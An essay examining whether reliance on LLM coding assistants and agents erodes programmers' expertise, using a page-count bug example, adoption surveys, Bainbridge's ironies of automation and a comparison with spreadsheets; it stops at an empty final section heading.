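# Do AI coding tools erode programmers' expertise? The argument and the comparison with spreadsheets

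## Delegating code to language models, and what it means to lose a skill

For most of the history of programming, people typed nearly every line of code themselves. Since 2021, programmers have used large language models (LLMs) to write a growing share of it. LLMs are programs trained on large amounts of text and code that write text or code in response to instructions. Some developers and teachers think that relying on them erodes programmers' expertise. Others think it only changes what that expertise consists of, and they often compare LLMs to the spreadsheet, which automated much of bookkeepers' arithmetic in the 1980s.

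*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, traces the stages in which this help developed. From 1996, Microsoft's IntelliSense looked up valid names while the programmer typed, but it could not write new code. GitHub Copilot, which previewed in June 2021, used an LLM to propose whole lines and functions. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and made chat assistants familiar. These LLMs answer questions and offer code, which the programmer must then place in the program. Coding agents arrived in 2024 and 2025. They are LLM systems that edit files, run programs and fix errors themselves while the programmer instructs and reviews.

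### One bug, four ways

For example, an online shop might list a customer's past orders twenty to a page, and a customer with exactly 40 orders might complain about an empty third page. The faulty line is `pages = total // 20 + 1`, where `//` divides and drops the remainder. For 45 orders it correctly gives 2 + 1 = 3 pages, but for 40 it also gives 3, which is one too many. The line is wrong only for exact multiples of twenty, so the fault could go unnoticed for years.

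Working by hand, the programmer opens the customer's account and sees the blank page. She suspects either an empty order in the database or a page count that is too high. She tries accounts with 39 and 41 orders, finds nothing wrong with either, and settles on the page count. She traces the number on the screen back through the program to the line that computes it. She remembers how the language writes whole-number division and changes the line to `(total + 19) // 20`, which gives 2 pages for 40 orders and 3 for 45. Then she considers what else the change might have broken. For a new customer with no orders, the old line gave one page and the new line gives none, so the screen would show "page 1 of 0". She sets a minimum of one page.

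Autocomplete changes little of this. She still guesses at the cause and finds the line. But when she deletes the old formula and starts typing, the editor suggests the new one, and she presses a key to accept it. She no longer has to recall the syntax, but she has to judge a line she did not write.

With a chat assistant, the programmer pastes in the complaint and the function she suspects. The assistant gives the division as the likely cause and supplies a corrected line. She still does part of the tracing, because she had to know which function to paste, but the hypothesis about the cause comes from the assistant.

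With a coding agent, the programmer forwards the complaint and asks for a fix. The agent searches the code, reproduces the fault, edits the line, writes a test for 40 orders, runs it and presents the change for approval. A good agent in 2026 will often check the case of a customer with no orders too. If it doesn't, only the programmer can notice, and she has not yet looked at the code.

| Step | By hand | Autocomplete | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
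|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | Programmer | Programmer | Mostly the assistant | Agent |
| Trace the fault | Programmer | Programmer | Shared: she picks the code to paste | Agent |
| Recall syntax | Programmer | Mostly the tool | Assistant | Agent |
| Judge the fix | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer, if she reads it |

The debate is about the bottom right cell. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for a style in which the developer forgets that the code exists. A month later the software developer Simon Willison argued that it is not vibe coding if an LLM wrote every line but the programmer reviewed, tested and understood it all, a distinction that Michels and colleagues adopt. In the shop example, a vibe coder loads the customer's page, sees two pages of orders and approves. At the extreme, the developer Peter Steinberger described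 a workflow in which about a hundred agents work on one codebase and nobody stops to read what they write.

### How many programmers, and how much code

The highest adoption figures come from JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells its own AI agents. It surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, set quotas by region and reweighted the answers to match the world's developer population. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

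Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found a much lower figure. In its April 2026 poll, 37% of respondents used agents daily at work, up from 14% in 2025 (*Agents on a leash*, 2026). The poll included students, academics and executives, but the figure for developers alone was still only 40%. Sampling may explain some of the gap. Our World in Data, in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), cautions that people choose to take part in Stack Overflow's annual survey, which the site promotes mainly through its own channels. A cautious estimate is that between two-fifths and two-thirds of professional programmers were using an agent every day by the middle of 2026.

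In the same JetBrains survey, developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their work code from the previous month outright. They wrote another 38% with some AI assistance and 27% entirely by hand (JetBrains, *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). The shares add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges, such as 21%–40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports this figure and adds that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. At the end of 2024, AI helped write around a third of new functions in the United States, according to an estimate based on Python code in the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already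 writing almost one third of new software code*.

For lost skill, the variation among developers matters more than the average. In the JetBrains survey, one developer in five wrote no code without AI, while nearly a quarter still wrote most of theirs by hand. Senior developers have the most skill to lose, yet they are among those practising least. About a quarter of them had agents generate more than 80% of their code, a larger share than among juniors, who tended to write code with AI assistance.

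All of these are self-reports, and researchers have tried to check them against the code itself. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 12,794 projects created after August 2025 on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, for configuration files and signatures that agents leave behind. They found these traces in 72% to 76% of the new projects, against 26% to 33% of older ones. The median share of AI-assisted commits (a commit is one saved batch of changes) was close to 30% in the new projects and 10% in the old. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, so the sample overrepresents enthusiasts. Still, the work is ordinary programming. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an earlier study by the same team, found that most AI-assisted commits add features or fix bugs.

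Traces also undercount the use of agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) counted commits by Anthropic's Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025. A search for the agent's own account found 28,154 commits, and adding signatures in commit messages raised the count to 850,157. Many agents work under the programmer's own name and leave no mark, so any count of marks is a minimum, including the 20.9% of proposed changes to public Python projects that the tracker Amplifying attributed to agents in May 2026. Surveys can err the other way, since people may overstate a fashionable habit. Roughly half of professional code is a fair working estimate of AI's share in mid-2026, but an uncertain one.

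### What there is to lose

Programming skill has at least five parts, and the shop's blank-page bug involves all of them. Writing means turning an intention into correct code, such as a formula that rounds up. Reading means working out what existing code does, including for inputs nobody mentioned. Debugging means tracing a symptom to its cause, here by looking at the accounts with 39 and 41 orders. Design means deciding how to divide a program into pieces, for instance having one function compute the page count so that a mistake isn't repeated in six places. The last part is knowledge specific to one system, which textbooks don't cover, such as the fact that this shop prints "page 1 of N" from the same number or that the phone app has its own copy of the formula.

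A person can have some of these parts without the others. A newly hired expert writes and reads code superbly but knows nothing about the shop, while a clerk who has looked after the shop's code for a decade may know the shop well but write and read code poorly. So "programmers are losing their skills" is not a definite claim until we say which skills.

Debugging, which many programmers would put at the centre of their craft, is already among the tasks they most often hand over to AI tools, along with writing code. Among developers who use AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% use it for debugging, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

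Yet using the tools well seems to require the same skills. Alencar, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice*, surveyed 75 software engineers with at most two years' experience, all of them active LLM users. The engineers said that to use the tools well they relied on debugging, testing, reasoning about a program's architecture and checking the output. This was a small convenience sample, and the self-reported answers show what beginners believe they need, which may differ from what they use. The answers do fit a larger survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Under 7% of those who answered the question said they trust AI output for many tasks including important decisions, while 48% said they trust it when they can easily verify it, an ability that depends on what they know.

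### Atrophy, failure to acquire and deskilling

People use "losing skills" for three different things, and an argument about one of them is often no argument about the others.

Skill atrophy is the loss of an ability through disuse. A programmer with fifteen years of experience could once find a page-count bug in ten minutes. After two years of forwarding bug reports to a coding agent, she stares at the code for an hour.

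Failure to acquire a skill means never gaining it, because the tool did the work that would have been practice. A student whose assistant corrected every such slip has never spent an evening hunting for one, and has no habit of trying 39, 40 and 41. Testing this student before and after using the tool would show no decline, because the student never had the skill. Any damage would appear only in comparison with students who learned without the tool.

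Deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job requires, and it can happen without any worker losing skill. Satellite navigation, for example, lets a newcomer drive passengers around a strange city without memorising its streets. A veteran driver may then earn less for his knowledge, even though he knows the streets as well as ever.

Losing a skill through atrophy, or never acquiring it, is not always bad. Few people regret being unable to work out square roots on paper. The worrying case is erosion, in which the remaining work still needs the missing skill. Showing that people lack a skill and showing that the work still needs it require different tests.

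### Good output says little about the person

Programmers who use AI may produce more working code and still be losing skill, because you can't tell from the finished program whether they understood it. In the shop example, the corrected line is the same whether the programmer reasoned her way to it or approved it unread. The two programmers differ in unaided performance, which is how well each does the task without the AI tool. Nor does delegation show that skill has been lost, since someone who delegates everything may have kept every ability.

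*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies that compared programming with and without AI, and pooled the results for productivity and learning separately. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. For productivity, in measures such as time to finish a task, g was 0.33 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. For learning, measured by exam results, g was 0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47, which is consistent with moderate harm as well as a real benefit.

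The exam results varied widely between studies, and the strongest factor the team found was whether students could use AI during the exam. Seven of the ten learning studies forbade it and three allowed it. An exam taken with AI measures the student and the assistant together, so averaging it with a closed exam mixes two different measurements. The studies appeared between 2022 and 2025, mostly before agents were common, and their productivity figure is a poor guide to what programmers can do with the tools of late 2026. Measuring skill has also become harder since then, because as tools do more of the work, we can learn less about the programmer from the output.

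*AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports a European survey in which 94% of IT professionals said their workplace already uses AI tools and 82% said learning to code remains worthwhile. People in the debate agree that programmers now write far less code by hand, but they disagree about what learning to code is for. Some argue that people can judge code only because they have spent years writing and repairing it, so a profession that stops practising will slowly lose the ability to supervise its tools, and newcomers will never gain it. Others argue that writing code by hand was always a means to an end, and that expertise is moving to deciding what to build, designing it and checking the result, much as bookkeepers moved on from adding columns. Some go further and expect the tools to need less and less human checking, in which case even a real loss of skill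 might do little harm.

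## The case that reliance erodes expertise

Most people who warned in 2026 that programmers are losing their skills use coding agents themselves, and their case begins with what they noticed in their own work. They argue that skills fade without use, and that agents take away the debugging and failed attempts programmers learn from. They also argue that directing an agent well requires skills that programmers stop practicing when they direct one, and that whole teams stop understanding the systems they run.

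### Unused skills fade

Jarett Malouf has programmed for more than a decade and works at a large technology company. When a colleague sends him a technical question, he pastes the conversation into an AI agent. In meetings he sometimes types a question to the agent while someone is still asking it, then puts the answer into his own words. In 2026 he took a coding test to see whether he could still pass one. The problem was simple, and he could have taught the solution, but he could not write the code and gave up. In *Stack Underflow*, an essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, Malouf (2026) reports that he still knew how to structure a program but that "the muscles of execution had withered." He could no longer use Java to build a tree, a branching data structure that students learn early on.

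Malouf calls this de-skilling, but it is atrophy, since he once had the ability. His evidence is a test of himself on one day, with no earlier score for comparison. The test also mainly covered writing code. He did not test how well he reads unfamiliar code or traces a fault, skills that matter more for checking an agent's work.

The software engineer Addy Osmani makes the point more generally in *Skill Atrophy*, comparing developers to pilots who rely on autopilot and surgeons who seldom operate. He thinks someone who hands over debugging and design may be slower and less confident when the AI is unavailable. In November 2026 TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* carried a similar warning from Osmani, an Anthropic engineer, so the two warnings are not independent. He said that nothing in his working day now forces him to think critically, and that unused skills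 vanish "probably faster than you might guess." He has no commercial motive to exaggerate, since Anthropic sells a coding agent, but his remark about speed is a guess.

### Agents remove the failures that teach

In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) describes how he learned JavaScript, C++ and graphics programming. He guessed how something worked, often badly, watched it fail, looked for an explanation on Stack Overflow or in a manual, and tried again. He calls these rounds "reps," as in weightlifting, and credits thousands of them for the judgment he uses today.

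An agent can finish a task without giving the programmer any practice. In the online shop, the programmer who worked by hand had two possible causes in mind and learned something by ruling one out. If she had forwarded the complaint to an agent, she would never have made a guess that could turn out wrong. Osmani thinks even an attentive person learns little from a fix that works the first time, because mistakes make people ask what they missed. He worries most about developers some three years into their careers, who may receive plausible code before they can judge it.

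Vicki Boykis (2026), also a software developer, calls default code generation "antithetical to skill retention" and likens it to pulling a slot machine's lever and getting a solution. In *Agentic Coding Is a Trap*, the developer Lars Faye (2026) estimates that reviewing code is at best half of learning to program, so a junior who only reviews misses the other half. He cites Sandor Nyako, who oversees 50 engineers at LinkedIn and asked them not to use the tools for work that requires critical thinking or problem-solving.

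None of this shows that people learn only from failure. Osmani's generation learned by hand because there was no other way, so there is no comparison group of peers who learned differently. The advocates do have one controlled experiment, by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, in which engineers who learned a new library with AI did worse on a quiz than those who learned it without AI.

In *Don't Outsource the Learning*, Osmani (2026) would happily delegate boilerplate and throwaway scripts to agents. For other work, he advises writing two or three sentences about a bug's likely cause before asking for a fix, and asking for an explanation before asking for code. He also suggests reviewing the result as if a junior colleague had submitted it, and occasionally rebuilding a piece of the model's code from scratch to find out what one has lost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have shipped learning modes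 that make the user do some of the thinking, but he says almost nobody uses them for production work. He would rather ship 80% of what he could have and learn everything he needed to than do the reverse.

### Supervision needs the skills it leaves idle

Programmers who accept all of this may still answer that their job is now to direct the AI and check its code. Faye replies that only a skilled developer can spot the problems in thousands of lines of generated code. He quotes a study by Anthropic, whose researchers call this the "paradox of supervision": "supervising Claude requires the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse."

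The argument that reliance on automation erodes expertise is much older than LLMs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it for industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

She begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator does the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

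Taking over from an automated system requires skill. When experienced operators moved a plant's output from one level to another, they made few adjustments and the output changed smoothly. When inexperienced operators did it, the output swung back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may be a novice again when he takes the controls. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

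People also recall knowledge less easily when they use it less often. Bainbridge thought that people build working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens, and that they would not retain what they learned from classroom teaching alone. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

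The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over suddenly has only minimal information to act on.

Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge considered an impossible task.

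Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. The psychologist James Reason, quoted in Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013), made the same observation that operators get too little practice when a system seldom fails. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, training them on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted the training to teach general strategies.

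Much of this applies to programming. The usual advice for LLMs is to have a human check the results, and *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's point to that human, whose competence fades while he checks. Her remark about riding on older skills fits especially well. Faye accepts that senior engineers have always grown rusty after moving into management, but they had decades of practice first. He objects to moving people without that practice straight into supervising. In the *Journal of Expertise*, Rousse and Scapini describe a new kind of expert, the "AI orchestrator," who validates work he may be unable to do, while the entry-level jobs that used to develop such judgment appear to be declining.

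Two parts of Bainbridge's argument apply less well to programming. Her evidence of deterioration mostly concerns manual control, and she concluded that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers." A plant operator may have only minutes to respond, and programmers face similar pressure only during live outages. A programmer who approves a change to the page count usually has all afternoon and can look up whatever she has forgotten.

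The other difference is that the programmer has too much to look at, whereas Bainbridge's operator had too little. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. In response, employees built tools to monitor the agents. Hochstein (2026) connects this in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* to cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of the automation of the early 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes the work people do and creates some new work, rather than simply reducing it.

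Faye recommends taking regular breaks from LLM tools. A critic first took him to mean that programmers should type all their code by hand, then corrected the error after Faye objected (MPT Solutions, in *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026)). The critic would put the safeguards in tests, automatic checks and a log of past mistakes rather than in the programmer's head. These help with known mistakes, but a test for 40 orders won't catch a bug that affects a customer with no orders until a person or an agent thinks of that case.

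### Comprehension debt

A team can stop understanding a system even if every member's skill is intact. Osmani (2026) calls this comprehension debt and, in *Comprehension Debt*, defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. thenote.app's *Comprehension debt* credits the term to Jason Gorman, who used it in 2025. It adapts "technical debt," programmers' name for shortcuts that make later changes harder. Comprehension debt can be harder to notice than technical debt, which shows up as slow builds and tangled code, because code that nobody understands may be tidy and pass every test.

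In *cognitive debt revisited*, the software engineering researcher Margaret Storey (2026) lists the symptoms of what she calls cognitive debt: developers lose confidence when they change things, reviews get heavier, debugging gets harder, newcomers take longer to settle in, and people are stressed and tired. These signs are plausible, but an understaffed team without AI would show most of them too, so they cannot establish the cause.

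Osmani also proposes a mechanism, taken from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School. Someone who offloads a task still judges the answer, while someone who surrenders never forms a view of her own to compare it with. In Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 1,372 participants accepted the AI's wrong answers 73% of the time and grew more confident when AI was available (Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*). In Osmani's software example, a reviewer approves a 600-line change because the names look sensible and the tests pass. The next change to that code is then harder to judge, because she must first work out the part she skipped. The experiments tested general reasoning, not code review, so the 73% doesn't measure how often programmers approve bad code.

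Florian Herrengt imagines where this leads in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in August. A team asks AI to fix the same strange bug for the fourth time. Someone asks the developer who worked on the feature where the data comes from. He doesn't know, so he asks Claude, and neither of them can tell whether any of its long, confident answer is true. The scene is hypothetical, but Willison, who has nearly 30 years' experience, has said something similar about his own projects. Faye quotes him as lacking a firm mental model of what his applications can do, which makes each new feature harder to reason about.

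James Phoenix thinks the worry is overblown. In *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable* (2026), he accepts that the gap exists but would close it only on demand, by producing an explanation whenever somebody needs one. If getting that explanation takes almost no effort, he argues, the debt doesn't matter. I find this persuasive for a developer who can tell a correct explanation from a wrong one. Herrengt's two colleagues got their explanation immediately and with almost no effort, but it was no use to them because neither could judge it. So easily obtained explanations reduce comprehension debt only where programmers have kept their skill at reading code.

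Nor does every program need an owner who understands it. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, maintains that nobody can offload understanding to AI and that owning software depends on it. Even so, he exempts prototypes and software that people make for their own use. (His third exemption is cyberattacks, where the risk falls on somebody else.)

### How fast do skills fade?

Malouf asks whether AI will get better at writing and debugging code fast enough to make up for what engineers are forgetting. The answer depends on how quickly an unused skill fades, where the decline stops, and how long recovery takes, and neither he nor the other essayists have those numbers. The loss is a nuisance if the veteran who now spends an hour on the page-count bug can recover with a weekend of practice, but if recovery takes a year, a company whose agents fail has a serious problem.

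Personal reports can't measure how much skill programmers lose, because a person who feels rusty may have lost a great deal or may only be out of the habit. There are many such reports, including one from a developer with 30 years' experience who told the writer Cal Newport that he feels his skills atrophying (Stemmler, in *agentic coding is a trap*, a commentary on Faye's essay). But programmers can misjudge even simple facts about their own work. Vivian Voss recalls a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in code they knew well. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgment is still a reason for caution about personal reports.

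The remedies that advocates of this view propose can work only if skills fade slowly enough for a few hours of practice a week to maintain them. Osmani recommends writing some code without the agent every week, which is close to Bainbridge's spell of manual control in each shift. If that much practice is enough, experienced programmers are in much less danger than Malouf's "de-skilling epidemic" suggests.

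Beginners have no skill to maintain, and a few hours of practice a week would take a very long time to add up to Osmani's thousands of reps. The worry is that they will fail to acquire the skill. That doesn't depend on how fast skills decay, and researchers can test it directly. I therefore think the erosion case is stronger for beginners than for the veterans who wrote most of these essays.

### The charge of nostalgia

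Scott Hanselman, who has been paid to program for 35 years, compares the arrival of AI coding tools to earlier changes he has seen. In *Is the craft dead?* (2026), he likens it to the move from assembler, a notation close to the machine's own instructions, to the higher-level language C, and to the time when programmers began pasting answers from Stack Overflow. He still values taste and craftsmanship, but on this view every generation raises the same alarm.

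People who argue that AI tools erode expertise have asked whether they are just resisting change. In *Build to Last* (2025), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, asked Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, "Are we old men yelling at the clouds". Lattner said he shared Howard's concerns. Some of the concern is plainly grief. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, the author wonders whether he will ever again get the same satisfaction from writing something difficult. That loss is real, but it isn't evidence that expertise is eroding, since a programmer would miss the work just as much if the skill had become useless.

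Faye concedes that programmers distrusted FORTRAN, an early high-level language, and predicted that it would bring more bugs. But he says those fears were speculative, whereas developers now report actual losses, and that nobody who moved from C++ to Java complained of brain fog. This argument relies on the same personal reports, so it is weaker than his other point, that "a higher level of ambiguity is not a higher level of abstraction." A compiler, the program that turns C into machine instructions, follows fixed rules, so programmers could learn to trust it and stop reading its output. An agent given the same complaint about a blank page twice may write two different fixes, and one of them may fail to handle the customer with no orders.

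Voss grants that abstraction has made skills obsolete since programming began, and that this was mostly progress. Almost nobody counts machine cycles by hand now, because compilers do it better. Reading code could become obsolete too, but only once programmers can skip reading an agent's output as safely as they skip reading a compiler's.

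## The case that programming skill is changing or no longer needed

People who reject the erosion argument tend to give one or both of two replies. One is that skill is moving from writing code to specifying and judging it. The other is that the lost skill will stop mattering, because models will soon write and check code better than people can.

The two views differ on whether a programmer needs to understand the change her agent made to the online shop's page count. If skill has shifted to judging agents' changes, a programmer who can't follow this one is bad at her job, because that judgment is most of what the job still involves. If skill is becoming obsolete, she has lost nothing she needs, because another agent will check the change better than she would have.

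Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, reported a podcast interview in which Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, argued both that programming skill is changing and that it will soon stop mattering. He had not edited a line by hand since November, but he still checked the code because somebody has to make sure it is correct and safe. Engineers still have to understand the underlying principles, he said, but "in a year or two, it's not going to matter." The two claims are consistent as a forecast, but they are little help to beginners, who would hardly spend two years learning to judge code if that skill were about to become worthless.

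### Each layer of tools moved the work

Supporters of the relocation view usually start with history. Like Hanselman, Grady Booch, IBM's chief scientist for software engineering, points out that programmers have feared obsolescence before and that the profession adapted. He tells them in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*, "Your tools are changing, but your problems are not." Osmani's *The Factory Model* treats agents as the next step after frameworks and cloud services, and expects developers to define what they intend instead of writing instructions. Osmani has also warned of skill atrophy, which is compatible with this view because developers can lose a skill that their new work still requires.

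Before ChatGPT, Loukides (2020) predicted in *Automated Coding and the Future of Programming* that programming would not go away but would change in meaning. He recalled that in the 1960s and 1970s more programmers had the title "analyst," and that analysts asked what the problem was, how to divide it up and whether to solve it at all. He thought the industry's habit of counting lines of code had distracted it from those questions.

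The fullest recent version of this case is *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026). They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team will answer for. AI has reduced the work in the middle stage, which was already a smaller part of the job than outsiders assumed. Studies from before the LLM era found that developers spent anywhere between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, where agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. They conclude that people are still the bottleneck in deciding what to build and in delivering it.

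An agent can rewrite the shop's page-count formula in seconds. Somebody still has to decide what a customer with no orders should see, perhaps an empty page or an invitation to start shopping, and take the blame if the phone app breaks. Bill Nichols of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in *The End of the Coder?*, expects programmers to become "a scarce source of well-formed decisions." In pragdave's *It Still Takes a Programmer*, the programmer Dave Thomas compares business people to authors full of ideas they can't organise, and programmers to the book editors who arrange and cut. He thinks this editing skill mattered as much when programmers typed C++ as it does now.

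All this depends on people continuing to do the outer layers, and there is already evidence that they may not. Willison (2026), commenting on the sandwich argument, says that AI also helps him with deciding. Maguire (2026), in *If Syntax Was Never The Goal, What Is The Job Now?*, went further and had agents do the deciding. He wrote one paragraph asking for a page that searches customer orders. One agent turned it into user stories, requirements, assumptions and risks, a second made 16 tickets with priorities and acceptance criteria, and a third wrote the code for the top three. The first agent added requirements he had not thought to ask for, such as support for screen readers.

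Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once a team can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the decision stops being an advantage and people move on to harder ones. They see no limit to how hard these decisions can get, because software keeps getting more complex. Even if they are right, today's programmers may not be good at the harder decisions, and those decisions may have little to do with programming.

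Their other answer is that even if AI becomes reliable enough to work alone, societies can use law and shared norms to keep people accountable for what it ships. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting. This is a good reason to expect the job to survive, but a weaker reason to expect the skill to survive. A law can require an engineer to sign off on code without making the engineer any better than the agent at reading it. A crane operator no longer needs a labourer's strength but does need to know how a load will swing. The ability to read code could likewise become unnecessary or remain essential.

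### Judging without writing

The relocation view also depends on people being able to judge code they no longer write. Andrej Karpathy, who coined "vibe coding," thinks they can. In a remark collected in kexizeroing's *Developers’ views on AI in 2026*, he says that his ability to write code by hand is starting to atrophy, but that writing and reading are different capabilities, so "you can review code just fine even if you struggle to write it." He attributes this to the many small syntax details that a writer has to recall but a reader only has to recognise.

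That is plausible for Karpathy, who learned to read code during years of writing it. The best objection comes from Beckett (2026), who otherwise agrees with him. Beckett spent early 2026 interviewing for senior engineering posts, and in *The LLM Gap in Staff+ Interviews* he says he believes the job is now to operate an AI tool, deciding what to keep, what to rewrite and what not to generate. But he also thinks, much as Faye does, that nobody can judge generated code well without having written and debugged enough code themselves. He wants seniors to give juniors problems to solve without the AI tool, and to make them explain why a design is good or bad before a model does it for them.

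Goedecke wrote *How does AI impact skill formation?* in response to Shen and Tamkin's experiment at Anthropic, in which AI users scored poorly on a quiz. He doesn't dispute that engineers learn less from a task when they hand it to AI. He first argues that employers pay engineers to ship software, not to learn, and that people in other professions, such as doctors, have long had to study outside their ordinary work. He imagines engineers spending 20% of their time reading their own codebases to keep up their skills.

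Goedecke also argues that a programmer who learns less from each task can make up for it by doing more tasks. If she learns 75% as much per task with AI as she would without it, she breaks even by doing a third more tasks, and at twice the pace she learns one and a half times as much. This assumes that learning adds up across tasks, and the result depends heavily on both how much she learns per task and how many more tasks she does. If she learns only a quarter as much per task, she must do four times as many to break even. If releases are a fair measure of finished work, the 30% rise that Narayanan and Kapoor cite gives 0.75 × 1.3, or about 0.98, slightly less than she would have learned without AI. Goedecke doesn't claim to know the real numbers. He suspects that nothing quite replaces working through a codebase by hand, though the faster engineer may see more parts of the system.

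### The spreadsheet argument

In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a business student at Harvard, watched his accounting lecturer change one figure on a blackboard and then erase and rewrite every number that depended on it. Clerks did the same in paper ledgers, where one change could take hours of work with a pencil and calculator. Bricklin and his friend Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet with the modern layout, which recalculated everything at once. It went on sale in October 1979.

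*How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, by the economist Tim Harford for the BBC, describes how spreadsheets affected accountancy, and people now apply the same account to programming. The repetitive parts of the work disappeared, and what remained "required more judgement, more human skills." Because number-crunching had become cheap, companies wanted far more of it, and new jobs in finance grew up around changing assumptions and seeing how the results differed. The United States lost some 400,000 accounting clerks but gained 600,000 accountants.

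In this argument, writing code is the arithmetic of programming, laborious but routine. Proponents expect that because agents do it almost for free, companies will want much more software, and the people who used to write it will spend their time on analysis, deciding what the software should do and checking whether it does it. On this view, a programmer who can no longer write code well by hand should be judged no more harshly than an accountant who can't add a long column in her head.

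ddrake, in *Spreadsheets were the original agentic coding*, takes the comparison further and argues that spreadsheets gave programming to the masses 40 years before LLMs did. In C, a program that reads a list of numbers and prints their sum, minimum, maximum and average involves files, loops and pointers. In a spreadsheet it takes four short formulas. He imagines Lisa, who assigns billing codes to hospital procedures and knows that one insurer rejects the code all the others accept. With an agent she could build a small program that formats each claim correctly, without learning to program. Newport found small-business owners doing much the same, using AI to put together rough tools for their own operations. He compares this to a summer job he had in high school, when he wrote timesheet and inventory programs for a consulting firm and put no consultants out of work.

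The argument depends on the tool removing the routine part of a job and leaving the part that needs judgement. Harford himself shows that automation can do the opposite. His example is the Jennifer Unit, an earpiece that tells warehouse workers which items to pick, in steps so small that they need not think at all. Unlike the spreadsheet, which removed the dullest parts of an interesting job, it takes away the last thing that made a dull job interesting. Whether a coding agent is more like the spreadsheet or the Jennifer Unit depends on what it takes over. Cherny finds coding tedious and enjoys talking to users and thinking about large systems. For the programmer with the blank-page bug, the agent also took over guessing the cause and tracing it, which were the parts that required thought.

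A second difference weakens the comparison more. A spreadsheet carries out the formula that the accountant chose, whereas an agent chooses the formula. If the shop's page count had been in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet would have calculated `total // 20 + 1` correctly, and the programmer would still have had to find the mistake in the formula. With an agent, she is checking a formula she didn't choose, and being able to add, or to trust a machine that adds, doesn't help her do that.

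The spreadsheet comparison also carries a warning that advocates tend to leave out. In *snobby about excel* (Davies, 2026), the finance and economics writer Dan Davies calls Claude Code a potential "super-Excel." Companies already struggle with important figures that live in a spreadsheet on one employee's desktop. The problem is limited because a big enough spreadsheet becomes unmanageable and its owner finally calls the IT department. Agents could remove that limit, leaving companies with hundreds of home-made programs that have to work together. Davies wonders whether AI can clean up its own messes at reasonable expense. Introducing the essay, the economic historian Brad DeLong recalls a rule among serious professionals that people could tinker in Excel for themselves, but somebody had to rebuild, check and own anything real. On that reading, the history of spreadsheets supports the relocation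 view only where a professional takes over from the tinkerer.

ddrake accepts that most of these home-made programs will have flaws and replies that nobody would prefer a world without spreadsheets. To those who say that an agent's output is far harder to check, he answers that people also thought chess, Go and conversation were beyond computers, and were wrong each time. This is an argument about what computers can do. It does nothing to show that Lisa can tell whether her program works.

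### Testing an accountant on mental addition

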